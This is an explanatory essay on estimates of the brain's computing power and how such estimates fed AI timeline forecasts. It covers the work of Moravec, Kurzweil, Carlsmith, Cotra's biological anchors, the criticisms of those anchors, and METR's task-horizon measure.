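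That gives a range of about 6 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^16 around a middle value of 10^15, so the highest estimate is a few hundred times the lowest instead of 10,000 times. Carlsmith didn't do this calculation, which also assumes that the best guess is the middle of each range, measured in powers of ten.

But errors are often not independent. Kurzweil's number of points and his filter width both depend on how sharp he assumed the eye's image to be. If two of the four numbers in the example always err together in the same direction, the chance that the estimate falls between 10^12 and 10^16 drops from 88% to 78%, and the chance of reaching the top of the range rises from 1 in 81 to 1 in 27. Errors can also offset each other. The brain has a fixed energy supply, so if it has more synapses than expected, each is probably active less often.

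An author can also push an estimate toward the worst case by choosing high values throughout. A post published by the Foresight Institute starts with up to 100 billion neurons, each with up to 10,000 connections and firing up to 100 times a second, which gives 10^17. The author then divides by ten because of "all the 'up tos'" and because the brain isn't always fully active. Correcting the firing rate alone would lower the estimate by a factor of at least 100. No method of combining errors can correct for a term the author left out, such as computation inside dendrites.

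### Which factors matter most

| Choice | Values in use | Largest effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the model of a neuron | a simple threshold, or 10,000 electrical compartments | about 2 million |
| Output required of the retina | edges and motion, or every cell's pulses | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Signals per second at each synapse | 0.1 to 200 | 2,000 |
| Scaling factor from retina to brain | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
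| FLOPs per signal | 1 to 100 | 100 |
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 |

More accurate counts of the brain's neurons or synapses would hardly narrow the spread of estimates. The assumed firing rate used to account for much of the spread, but energy measurements have already ruled out the high values as averages. Recordings that detect quiet cells as reliably as active ones could narrow the remaining range of rates.

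It would be most useful to measure how a neuron in a living, behaving animal turns its inputs into pulses. If a simple model predicted the pulses well, the spread in the top row of the table would shrink from a factor of millions to perhaps a hundred. Carlsmith explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of his survey, that neuroscientists can't yet measure this reliably. They also often don't know what task a group of cells is performing, so it's hard to tell which mechanisms inside those cells contribute to it.

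The key experiment for the retina is to simplify the pulses in the optic nerve and find out when a person starts to see worse. Better implants would make that possible. Counting the retina's synapses would fix one of the possible scaling factors, but it wouldn't settle whether to scale by synapses, neurons or volume. Starting from other tissue is a better check on scaling. The two functional estimates in Kurzweil's 2005 book, based on a program that locates sounds and a simulation of part of the cerebellum, give 10^14 and 10^15 for the brain. Both are within a factor of ten of Moravec's result, but three cases are a small sample, and researchers picked them because they already had programs for them.

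### Ten bits per second

The target makes an even bigger difference if the program only has to match what a person does. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, while human behavior carries only about 10. (This is the same Meister who advised Carlsmith about the retina.)

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely options conveys ten bits. For the senses, Zheng and Meister start with a single cone in the eye, which can transmit about 270 bits per second, so six million cones can transmit 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has a million fibres. Each can send about 50 pulses a second under strong stimulation, at two bits per pulse, so the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second.

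For behavior, they define the information as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. This remaining uncertainty counts as noise. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Striking a key a millisecond late doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to this rate.

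Tasks that don't depend on finger speed give similar rates. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at one for 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits per second. The rate was 18 bits per second for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards and 5 for memorizing binary digits. Some entries in Zheng and Meister's list are higher, such as 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, so the figure of ten bits per second is right only to within a factor of about five.

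A program would have to produce up to 100 million bits per second to reproduce the signals in one optic nerve, but only ten bits per second to do the typist's job. A program doing the typist's job could ignore nearly everything in the image, which isn't possible when an estimate requires a network to predict every pulse.

A low output rate can still require a lot of computation. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, yet Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to make that choice. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, conveys about ten bits when it picks one of 1,000 categories, and uses about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOPs to do it. The figure of ten bits per second limits how much a program must output, but it can't be converted into FLOP/s.

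Counting neurons may overestimate the computing power needed. Zheng and Meister point out that a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce much of how monkeys make simple decisions, and that AlexNet has 650,000 units, as many as there are neurons in a few square millimeters of cortex. A fruit fly flies, navigates, fights and mates with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies, and nobody has a good explanation of what they are all for. If a much smaller network could do the same work, an estimate that includes computation for every neuron is too high.

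Meister offers a possible explanation in an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. A driver looks from the mirror to the speedometer to the road and needs a different ten bits from each. The brain may need a billion neurons to be able to switch so quickly. On that view, a program that matched a person would also need to be ready for any of thousands of small tasks, and the computing power needed for only one of them would be a poor guide to the total.

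Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about memory. Storing the strength of 10^14 synapses at five bits each would take about 50 terabytes. But the genome holds less than a gigabyte, and a person who learned ten bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would add less than four gigabytes. So the brain seems to have about 10,000 times as much storage as it needs. However, a short description can produce a large network that still takes a lot of computation to run. Izhikevich's simulation, for example, generated 10^15 synapses from a few rules. The excess storage is therefore not a reason to divide the synapse estimates by 10,000.

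### Objections to the ten bits

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks but said that with those signals included, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate." His objection matters for any estimate that covers the whole brain, because a robot that matched human behavior would also have to keep its balance.

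Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the subject, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. It assumed 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second, with every combination of positions equally likely. The real information is lower because a person's posture at one moment helps predict the next. But ten positions per group is coarse, since many joints can move by less than a degree, and counting finer positions would raise the figure.

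Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) argues that Zheng and Meister measured only high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times a second. Each turn also takes grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, but these aren't counted as long as the turn succeeds. The body, the spinal cord and feedback from the cube supply this complexity. A computer that controlled a hand would have to do some of the same work, so the low rate for decisions can't be used as a measure of all the brain's output. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster internal stream of plans that they never express.

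Earlier claims that people process information at a constant rate came from experiments with simple choices, such as pressing the key that matches a light. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a moving target. They separated predictable movements from corrections made after surprises, and found that the corrections contained more information as the task got harder. The rate therefore depends on the task, at least for continuous movement.

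Many people first object that they see much more than ten bits' worth of detail, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the center of gaze, and the rest of the scene seems sharp because people can look there whenever they like. Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain absorbs detail unconsciously, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex changed, but narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to only about two bits. The example answers the question well for simple statistics of the visual scene, but it doesn't rule out unconscious learning of richer patterns. They call that conceptually possible but say it lacks a convincing proposal.

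### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith used four methods: mechanistic, functional, limit and communication. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle to set an upper bound. The communication method uses the amount of information the brain moves around as evidence of how much it can compute, but he discussed this method only briefly and hadn't checked its estimates.

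Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which produces a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He counted the estimates from image recognition as weak evidence that this range isn't much too low. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

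These are statements of personal confidence. They are compatible with an almost 50% chance that 10^15 is too little, and with nearly any figure in the six powers of ten above it. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training. He consulted more than 30 experts but didn't try to get a representative sample, and he thought the way he found them may have favored people who expect low figures.

Carlsmith found the arguments for figures below his mechanistic range more convincing than those for figures above it. In the summary of his survey, he lists noise and redundancy among neurons as reasons why modeling each one may be excessive. Engineers might also find more efficient ways to do the same tasks, because evolution had to build a brain that could grow from a limited genome and run on little energy, and it could never start over with a new design. The figure could instead be higher if the exact timing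 of pulses matters more than simple models allow, or if digital hardware is poorly suited to imitating biology.

A more basic objection is that no single number exists, because "the computing power of the brain" could mean many things. Carlsmith agrees. He sorts the possible meanings of an equivalent to the brain into four groups and finds problems with every one. He therefore looks for an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain's abilities. More than one amount could qualify, and the program could work differently from the brain. He sets aside the question of how anyone would create such a program.

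Many of the estimates don't conflict if each is read as an amount of computing power that would be enough. If 10^14 operations per second are enough, then so are 10^17, and Moravec and Bostrom could both be right. They would contradict each other only if Bostrom had claimed that 10^17 was the minimum. The lower figure is more informative but harder to defend, because it depends on efficient programs for parts of the brain whose function nobody has worked out.

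## What faster hardware did to the forecasts

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster picks a price, looks up how many operations per second that much money buys now, and extends the trend until it reaches the estimate:

years to wait = log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available) × doubling time

By Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. His estimate for the brain is 100 million MIPS, which is 26.6 doublings away (the base-2 logarithm of 100 million). A $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2043 if it doubled every two years. Moravec had seen all three rates. Speed doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the late 1990s.

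A large error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only a few decades, because the forecasts assume that computing power doubles regularly. A thousandfold error equals almost exactly ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Change in the date from an error of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moravec, late 1990s | 10 years |
| 18 months | Moravec, 1980s | 15 years |
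| 2 years | Moravec, 1950s to 1970s | 20 years |
| 2.5 years | speed per dollar of graphics chips, 2006 to 2021 | 25 years |

The last rate is from a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The doubling time can affect the forecast as much as the brain estimate does. In the 1990 example, lengthening the doubling time from one year to 18 months delays the date by 13 years. At one doubling a year, the brain estimate would have to rise 10,000-fold to cause the same delay.

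### Moravec's dates

Moravec made at least five forecasts, for machines of very different prices:

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million of small processors | about 1986 |
| late 1970s | 10^12 | supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
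| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2009 | equal to a brain | $1,000 computer | 2029 to 2039 |

The earliest forecast started from the price of a small computer, the LSI-11. Moravec estimated that $1,000 would buy one with enough memory to be only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He needed a million computers, so the price had to fall by a factor of 1,000 for the same budget to cover them. He expected it to fall by a factor of 100 in five years, as mass production took hold, and by another factor of 10 in the five years after that.

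Prices fell much more slowly. In the mid-1980s a typical workstation, the Sun-3, cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS. A million dollars bought 100 of them, or about 100 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of what the forecast required. A workstation includes a screen and other equipment that the bare processors lacked, but these don't explain a factor of 10,000.

Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo program, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear nobody would pay for one, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. He therefore began to forecast when computing power would be cheap. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to pass his brain estimate within a decade, but he thought their owners would use them for physics. A machine that did what a person can do would make economic sense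 only when its "brain" cost about $1,000.

The 2009 forecast put the $1,000 machine about a decade later than Moravec had expected in 1998. Muehlhauser (2015) reports the forecast in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy.

### Was computing power what AI lacked?

Forecasts of when hardware will be fast enough predict when AI will arrive only if computing power is what holds AI back. Moravec argued that it was. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but an AI program still typically ran at about 1 MIPS, because AI laboratories had started with some of the largest computers in the world and then bought cheaper ones as their funding shrank and more groups shared it. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, transcribe speech and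 steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

He compared the problem to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the designer can improve the wing once it flies. In the same way, fast computers would let AI researchers try many crude methods and keep the ones that worked.

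John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power Moravec wanted.

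McCarthy then used Moravec's own numbers to argue against him. By those numbers, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image of a million pixels in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, researchers should have been able to show a computer fully understanding a single photograph, however slowly, but they couldn't because nobody had a program that could do it.

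Three decades later, McCarthy (2007) still held the same view. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needs a lot of computation to match people, that is evidence that its designers don't understand the task. He also wrote that most researchers believed AI needed new fundamental ideas, so no one could predict when it would arrive.

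The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's history in 1998. He asked why, if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, it wouldn't be better to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He also suspected that Moravec had picked favorable examples. Chess and speech recognition improved with faster machines, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they saw them as limited by computer speed. They worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge.

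Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would have increased their computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of progress, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Parallel supercomputers had also disappointed him. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. He agreed that programs needed a great deal of knowledge, but thought most of it was unconscious and would take a lot of computing power to use.

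The small version of ShuffleNet, an image-recognition network, does about as well as AlexNet and uses about 80 million FLOPs per image. Even if each FLOP took ten instructions, a PDP-10 could do that much arithmetic in under 15 minutes. McCarthy was therefore right that a computer of 1976 was fast enough to recognize an object in a photograph, given the right program and enough storage for the network's weights.

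Finding the program takes far more computation than running it. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, which would have taken a PDP-10 more than 15,000 years at a million per second. The main ideas behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s or earlier, but researchers could not show how well they worked until they had fast graphics chips and a million labeled photographs. The computer had to do most of the work of finding the program, which supports Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of progress, though he gave this reason less weight in 1976.

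### When the hardware arrived

The dates in the next table depend on numerical precision, which is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Supercomputers usually work with 64 bits, but neural networks can run on 16, 8 or 4, and a chip can do many more operations per second on shorter numbers. For the personal computers and the Cray-2, the table lists the makers' peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. The speeds for the other supercomputers were measured on Linpack, the test used for the TOP500 ranking. The two columns on the right cover machines launched by the end of 2025, at list prices.

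| Operations per second | Leading supercomputer | Machine vision at that time | $10,000 machine | $1,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1985, Cray-2 (64-bit) | finding edges and judging depth, usually not in real time | about 1997, Alpha workstation (64-bit) | 1998, PC with AMD K6-2 (32-bit) |
| 10^14 | 2005, Blue Gene/L (64-bit) | finding faces in snapshots | 2017, PC with NVIDIA Titan V (16-bit) | 2023, PC with NVIDIA RTX 4060 (8-bit) |
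| 10^16 | 2011, K computer (64-bit) | right label among five guesses for about 74% of ImageNet pictures | not reached | not reached |
| 10^18 | 2022, Frontier (64-bit) | right label on the first guess for about 91% | not reached | not reached |

By the time ordinary buyers could afford hardware of each speed, computer vision had improved further. In 2004 Moravec's company, SEEGRID, was building vehicles that navigated by sight using onboard computers that ran about 10^9 operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. By 2023 a neural network on a home computer could describe a photograph and answer simple questions about it.

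The speed of a $1,000 computer rose 100,000-fold between 1998 and 2023, doubling every 18 months. Part of the gain came from calculating with fewer bits per number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4060 graphics card does about 1.5 × 10^13 operations per second, which gives a doubling time of 22 months. Both rates are slower than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s.

Moravec's later hardware forecasts still did well. He expected 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030, and in 2014 a $1,499 graphics card from AMD passed that speed in 32-bit arithmetic. He expected 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s, which is when it arrived. Kurzweil was too optimistic. In his 2002 talk for Edge, he said $1,000 of computing would match his figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, in about twenty years. The RTX 5060, a $299 card from 2025, does about 3 × 10^14 in 4-bit arithmetic,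 roughly a sixty-fifth of Kurzweil's figure.

### A billion computers in one chip

In 1990, Kurzweil imagined using a billion personal computers for edge detection, each doing about 100,000 multiplications per second. One processor can now do that work, which requires 9 × 10^13 multiplications per second by his calculation. NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 came close. Its peak was 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip does about 6 × 10^13 multiplications per second. The A100 of 2020 does 1.56 × 10^14 multiplications per second.

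The A100 is about 1.56 billion times as fast as one of Kurzweil's computers. If such a computer ran at 10 million clock cycles per second, it took 100 cycles for each multiplication. The A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, which accounts for a factor of only 141. The remaining factor of about 11 million comes from doing more in each cycle. The chip has 432 units that each do 256 multiplications per cycle, for a total of 110,592, compared with a hundredth of a multiplication per cycle in 1990. Filtering an image suits this kind of hardware because the same weights apply to every pixel.

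A more efficient program would have shortened the wait by 14 years. Shrinking the image before filtering it reduces Kurzweil's figure to about 1.4 × 10^11 multiplications per second. In 2006, NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 GTX, a $599 graphics card for video games, could do about 1.7 × 10^11.

### Running a network and training one

Hardware that passed one of these figures did not produce human-level vision, partly because the figures cover only the compute needed to run a vision system. Training a network can take an enormous amount of compute even if running it takes little.

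ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, shows the difference. It classifies an image with about 10^10 multiplications, each followed by an addition, so roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOPs in all. To train it, a computer runs through 1.3 million labeled photographs about a hundred times. Each time it processes a photograph, it also has to work out how to adjust the network's weights, which roughly triples the arithmetic. The total is

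1.3 million × 100 × 3 × 2 × 10^10 ≈ 10^19 FLOPs.

At ten images per second, running the network takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A computer of that speed would need 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, to train it once, and researchers usually train many versions before they find a good one. Moravec's proposal of a factory computer a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own fits these numbers well, since it would finish the training in 14 hours.

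But training compute doesn't explain the whole delay. The fastest supercomputer of late 1996, Japan's CP-PACS, reached 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, enough to run ResNet-152 in real time and train it in about ten months. Yet the network didn't appear until 19 years later. In 1996 nobody had collected a million labeled photographs or found a way to train a network of 152 layers, and no laboratory would have given up the world's fastest computer for most of a year to find out whether one worked.

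### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of AI based on training compute is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she treated computing as a key bottleneck, which let her replace a vague question about AI with a measurable one about FLOPs.

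The "anchors" are quantities from biology that suggest how much training might take. One is the computation in a human childhood. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, does about 10^24 FLOPs in its first 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. Engineers usually do worse than nature at first, so Cotra raised this to a median of about 10^28, and she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight. At the other extreme is evolution, which needed all the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. She put that at roughly 10^41 FLOPs, nearly all of it in tiny worms. (A later review of her forecast gives 10^45.)

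Most of the weight went to anchors between these extremes, which start with a network about as large as the brain and ask how much data it would need:

training FLOPs = running FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term matters because a system may have to act for some time before it learns whether it did well. If a network runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 examples, training takes 10^29 FLOPs when each example lasts one second, about 4 × 10^32 when each lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10^36 when each lasts a year. The length of an example therefore changes the answer by more than seven powers of ten, while Carlsmith's range for signals between neurons covers four.

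Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how much algorithmic improvements would reduce the computation needed. Combining all this gave a median date of 2052. Hadshar, who compared the model with a forecasting tournament, reports that the model's best-guess probability that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2050 was about 46%.

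### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that no such calculation could work, whichever biological quantity it started from. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. That inference looks absurd because people know how differently a body and a chip use energy. Brains and AI systems probably use computation just as differently, and comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details of either.

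In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing, so they build their forecasts on it. He also thought the anchors were bound to be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computing and rarely forget the ones they find. If AI took until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to invent something better than training a brain-sized network.

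Cotra's model already accounted for improving algorithms, and she spread her probabilities over many possible computing requirements because she was uncertain which was right. Yudkowsky checked the model's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better methods halve the computation needed every two or three years, they would have made AI roughly 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. He found it implausible that a researcher using 2006 methods could have matched the systems of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation.

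A simpler defense of the anchors is that evolution designed the brain by blind trial and error, so engineers with as much computing power should be able to do as well. Yudkowsky answered that, if so, engineers would already have matched a spider's vision and agility, since supercomputers had far more computing power than a spider's brain. This is a good argument against predicting that AI will arrive as soon as computers match the brain's computing power. It is weaker against Cotra, whose model also requires a long and expensive training run, which nobody had tried for spiders.

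Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Cotra's model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that chips would keep improving, because even an extremely expensive method becomes affordable after enough decades of exponential growth. He also noted that Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and that she said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

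In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky says he believes that Open Philanthropy's timelines were badly wrong and influenced which projects got money. He published this so that others could check it before he argued the case at length.

### What Cotra got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses an analysis by John Crox to compare some of the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of chips, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3 times.

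Cotra's main source was a study of how much computation it took to train a network to match AlexNet. By 2019 a newer network could do it with one forty-fourth of the computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure and optimize it directly, as they could a score on ImageNet. Later research suggested the opposite, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy one like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

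Effective compute multiplies growth in computing by growth in algorithmic efficiency, so ten times as much computing, used three times as efficiently, counts as thirty times as much. Under Cotra's assumptions, it would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold from more computing and 3.0-fold from better algorithms. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve powers of ten. Crossing that distance would take nearly 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one, which would move a forecast starting in 2020 from about 2042 to about 2032.

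In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's forecast to include AI that speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. Crox corrected Davidson's more detailed model with Epoch AI's numbers, and it now gives 2030. Alexander takes the agreement with opinion in 2026 as a sign that the method was sound. But that opinion is itself a forecast, so agreement with it can't show that twelve powers of ten was the right distance.

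The choice of anchor turned out to matter less than the critics expected. Alexander finds that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Faster growth also makes any error in the anchor less important. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a 1,000-fold error moves the date by less than three years, compared with twenty when computers doubled in speed every two years. But this growth depends on companies spending several times as much every few years, which can't continue indefinitely. If growth slows, the choice of anchor will matter more again.

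Cotra's expectation of steady, measurable progress has held up better than Yudkowsky's prediction of a new paradigm, because no new approach replaced the training of large neural networks. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and that the date depended on how fast researchers' knowledge grew, which could not be learned by measuring the brain. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 consensus. Marius Hobbhahn had identified one reason in advance. The model used single values, not ranges, for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices, which made it overconfident.

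### The forecasts in late 2026

A computer can exceed one of the brain estimates and still be far below human level, while a system that needs less computing power can be very capable. The multimodal model Qwen3.8-27B uses about 5 × 10^10 FLOPs for each word or part of a word it writes. At 50 of these per second, it needs under 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Processing ten images per second would take about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, five times his estimate, even though the model is worse at interpreting images than at writing.

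The amount of computation used for training has also passed an estimate based on the brain. In 2022 Google trained the language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than a brain performs in 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. PaLM could explain jokes and solve school mathematics problems, but it could not do most people's jobs, so Cotra's decision to give the childhood anchor little weight was reasonable.

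Moravec was more accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 1998 he described human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to be submerged within half a century. In July 2026 several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best vision models still miscounted objects that ordinary people count correctly. He was wrong to place social interaction among the last abilities to arrive, at least for written conversation, which language models now handle fluently.

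Muehlhauser gave forecasts based on the brain's computing power "very little weight" in 2015. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain, yet nobody had built a robot that could live like a bee. The forecasts agreed with a survey of leading AI researchers, whose median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. But he suspected that many of those researchers had taken their dates from Moravec and Kurzweil, so the agreement added little evidence. His own 70% range for the arrival of human-level AI was 10 to 120 years away.

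Forecasters now rely more on what AI systems can do. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was approaching one day in early 2026, and by the end of the year the best models often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

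The forecast then has the same form as Moravec's, with task length instead of computing speed. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guesses that AI will start to speed up its own development substantially when its horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. Lengthening the horizon from one working day to one working month takes about 4.4 doublings, or two and a half years at METR's rate. If the necessary horizon is ten times as long, the forecast date is only two years later.

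This measure has an advantage over the brain figures because it includes improvements in algorithms, data and hardware without anyone having to estimate them separately. Its weakness is that the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, so a model with a horizon of one month on them may not be able to do a month of ordinary work. The measure also provides little information about vision.
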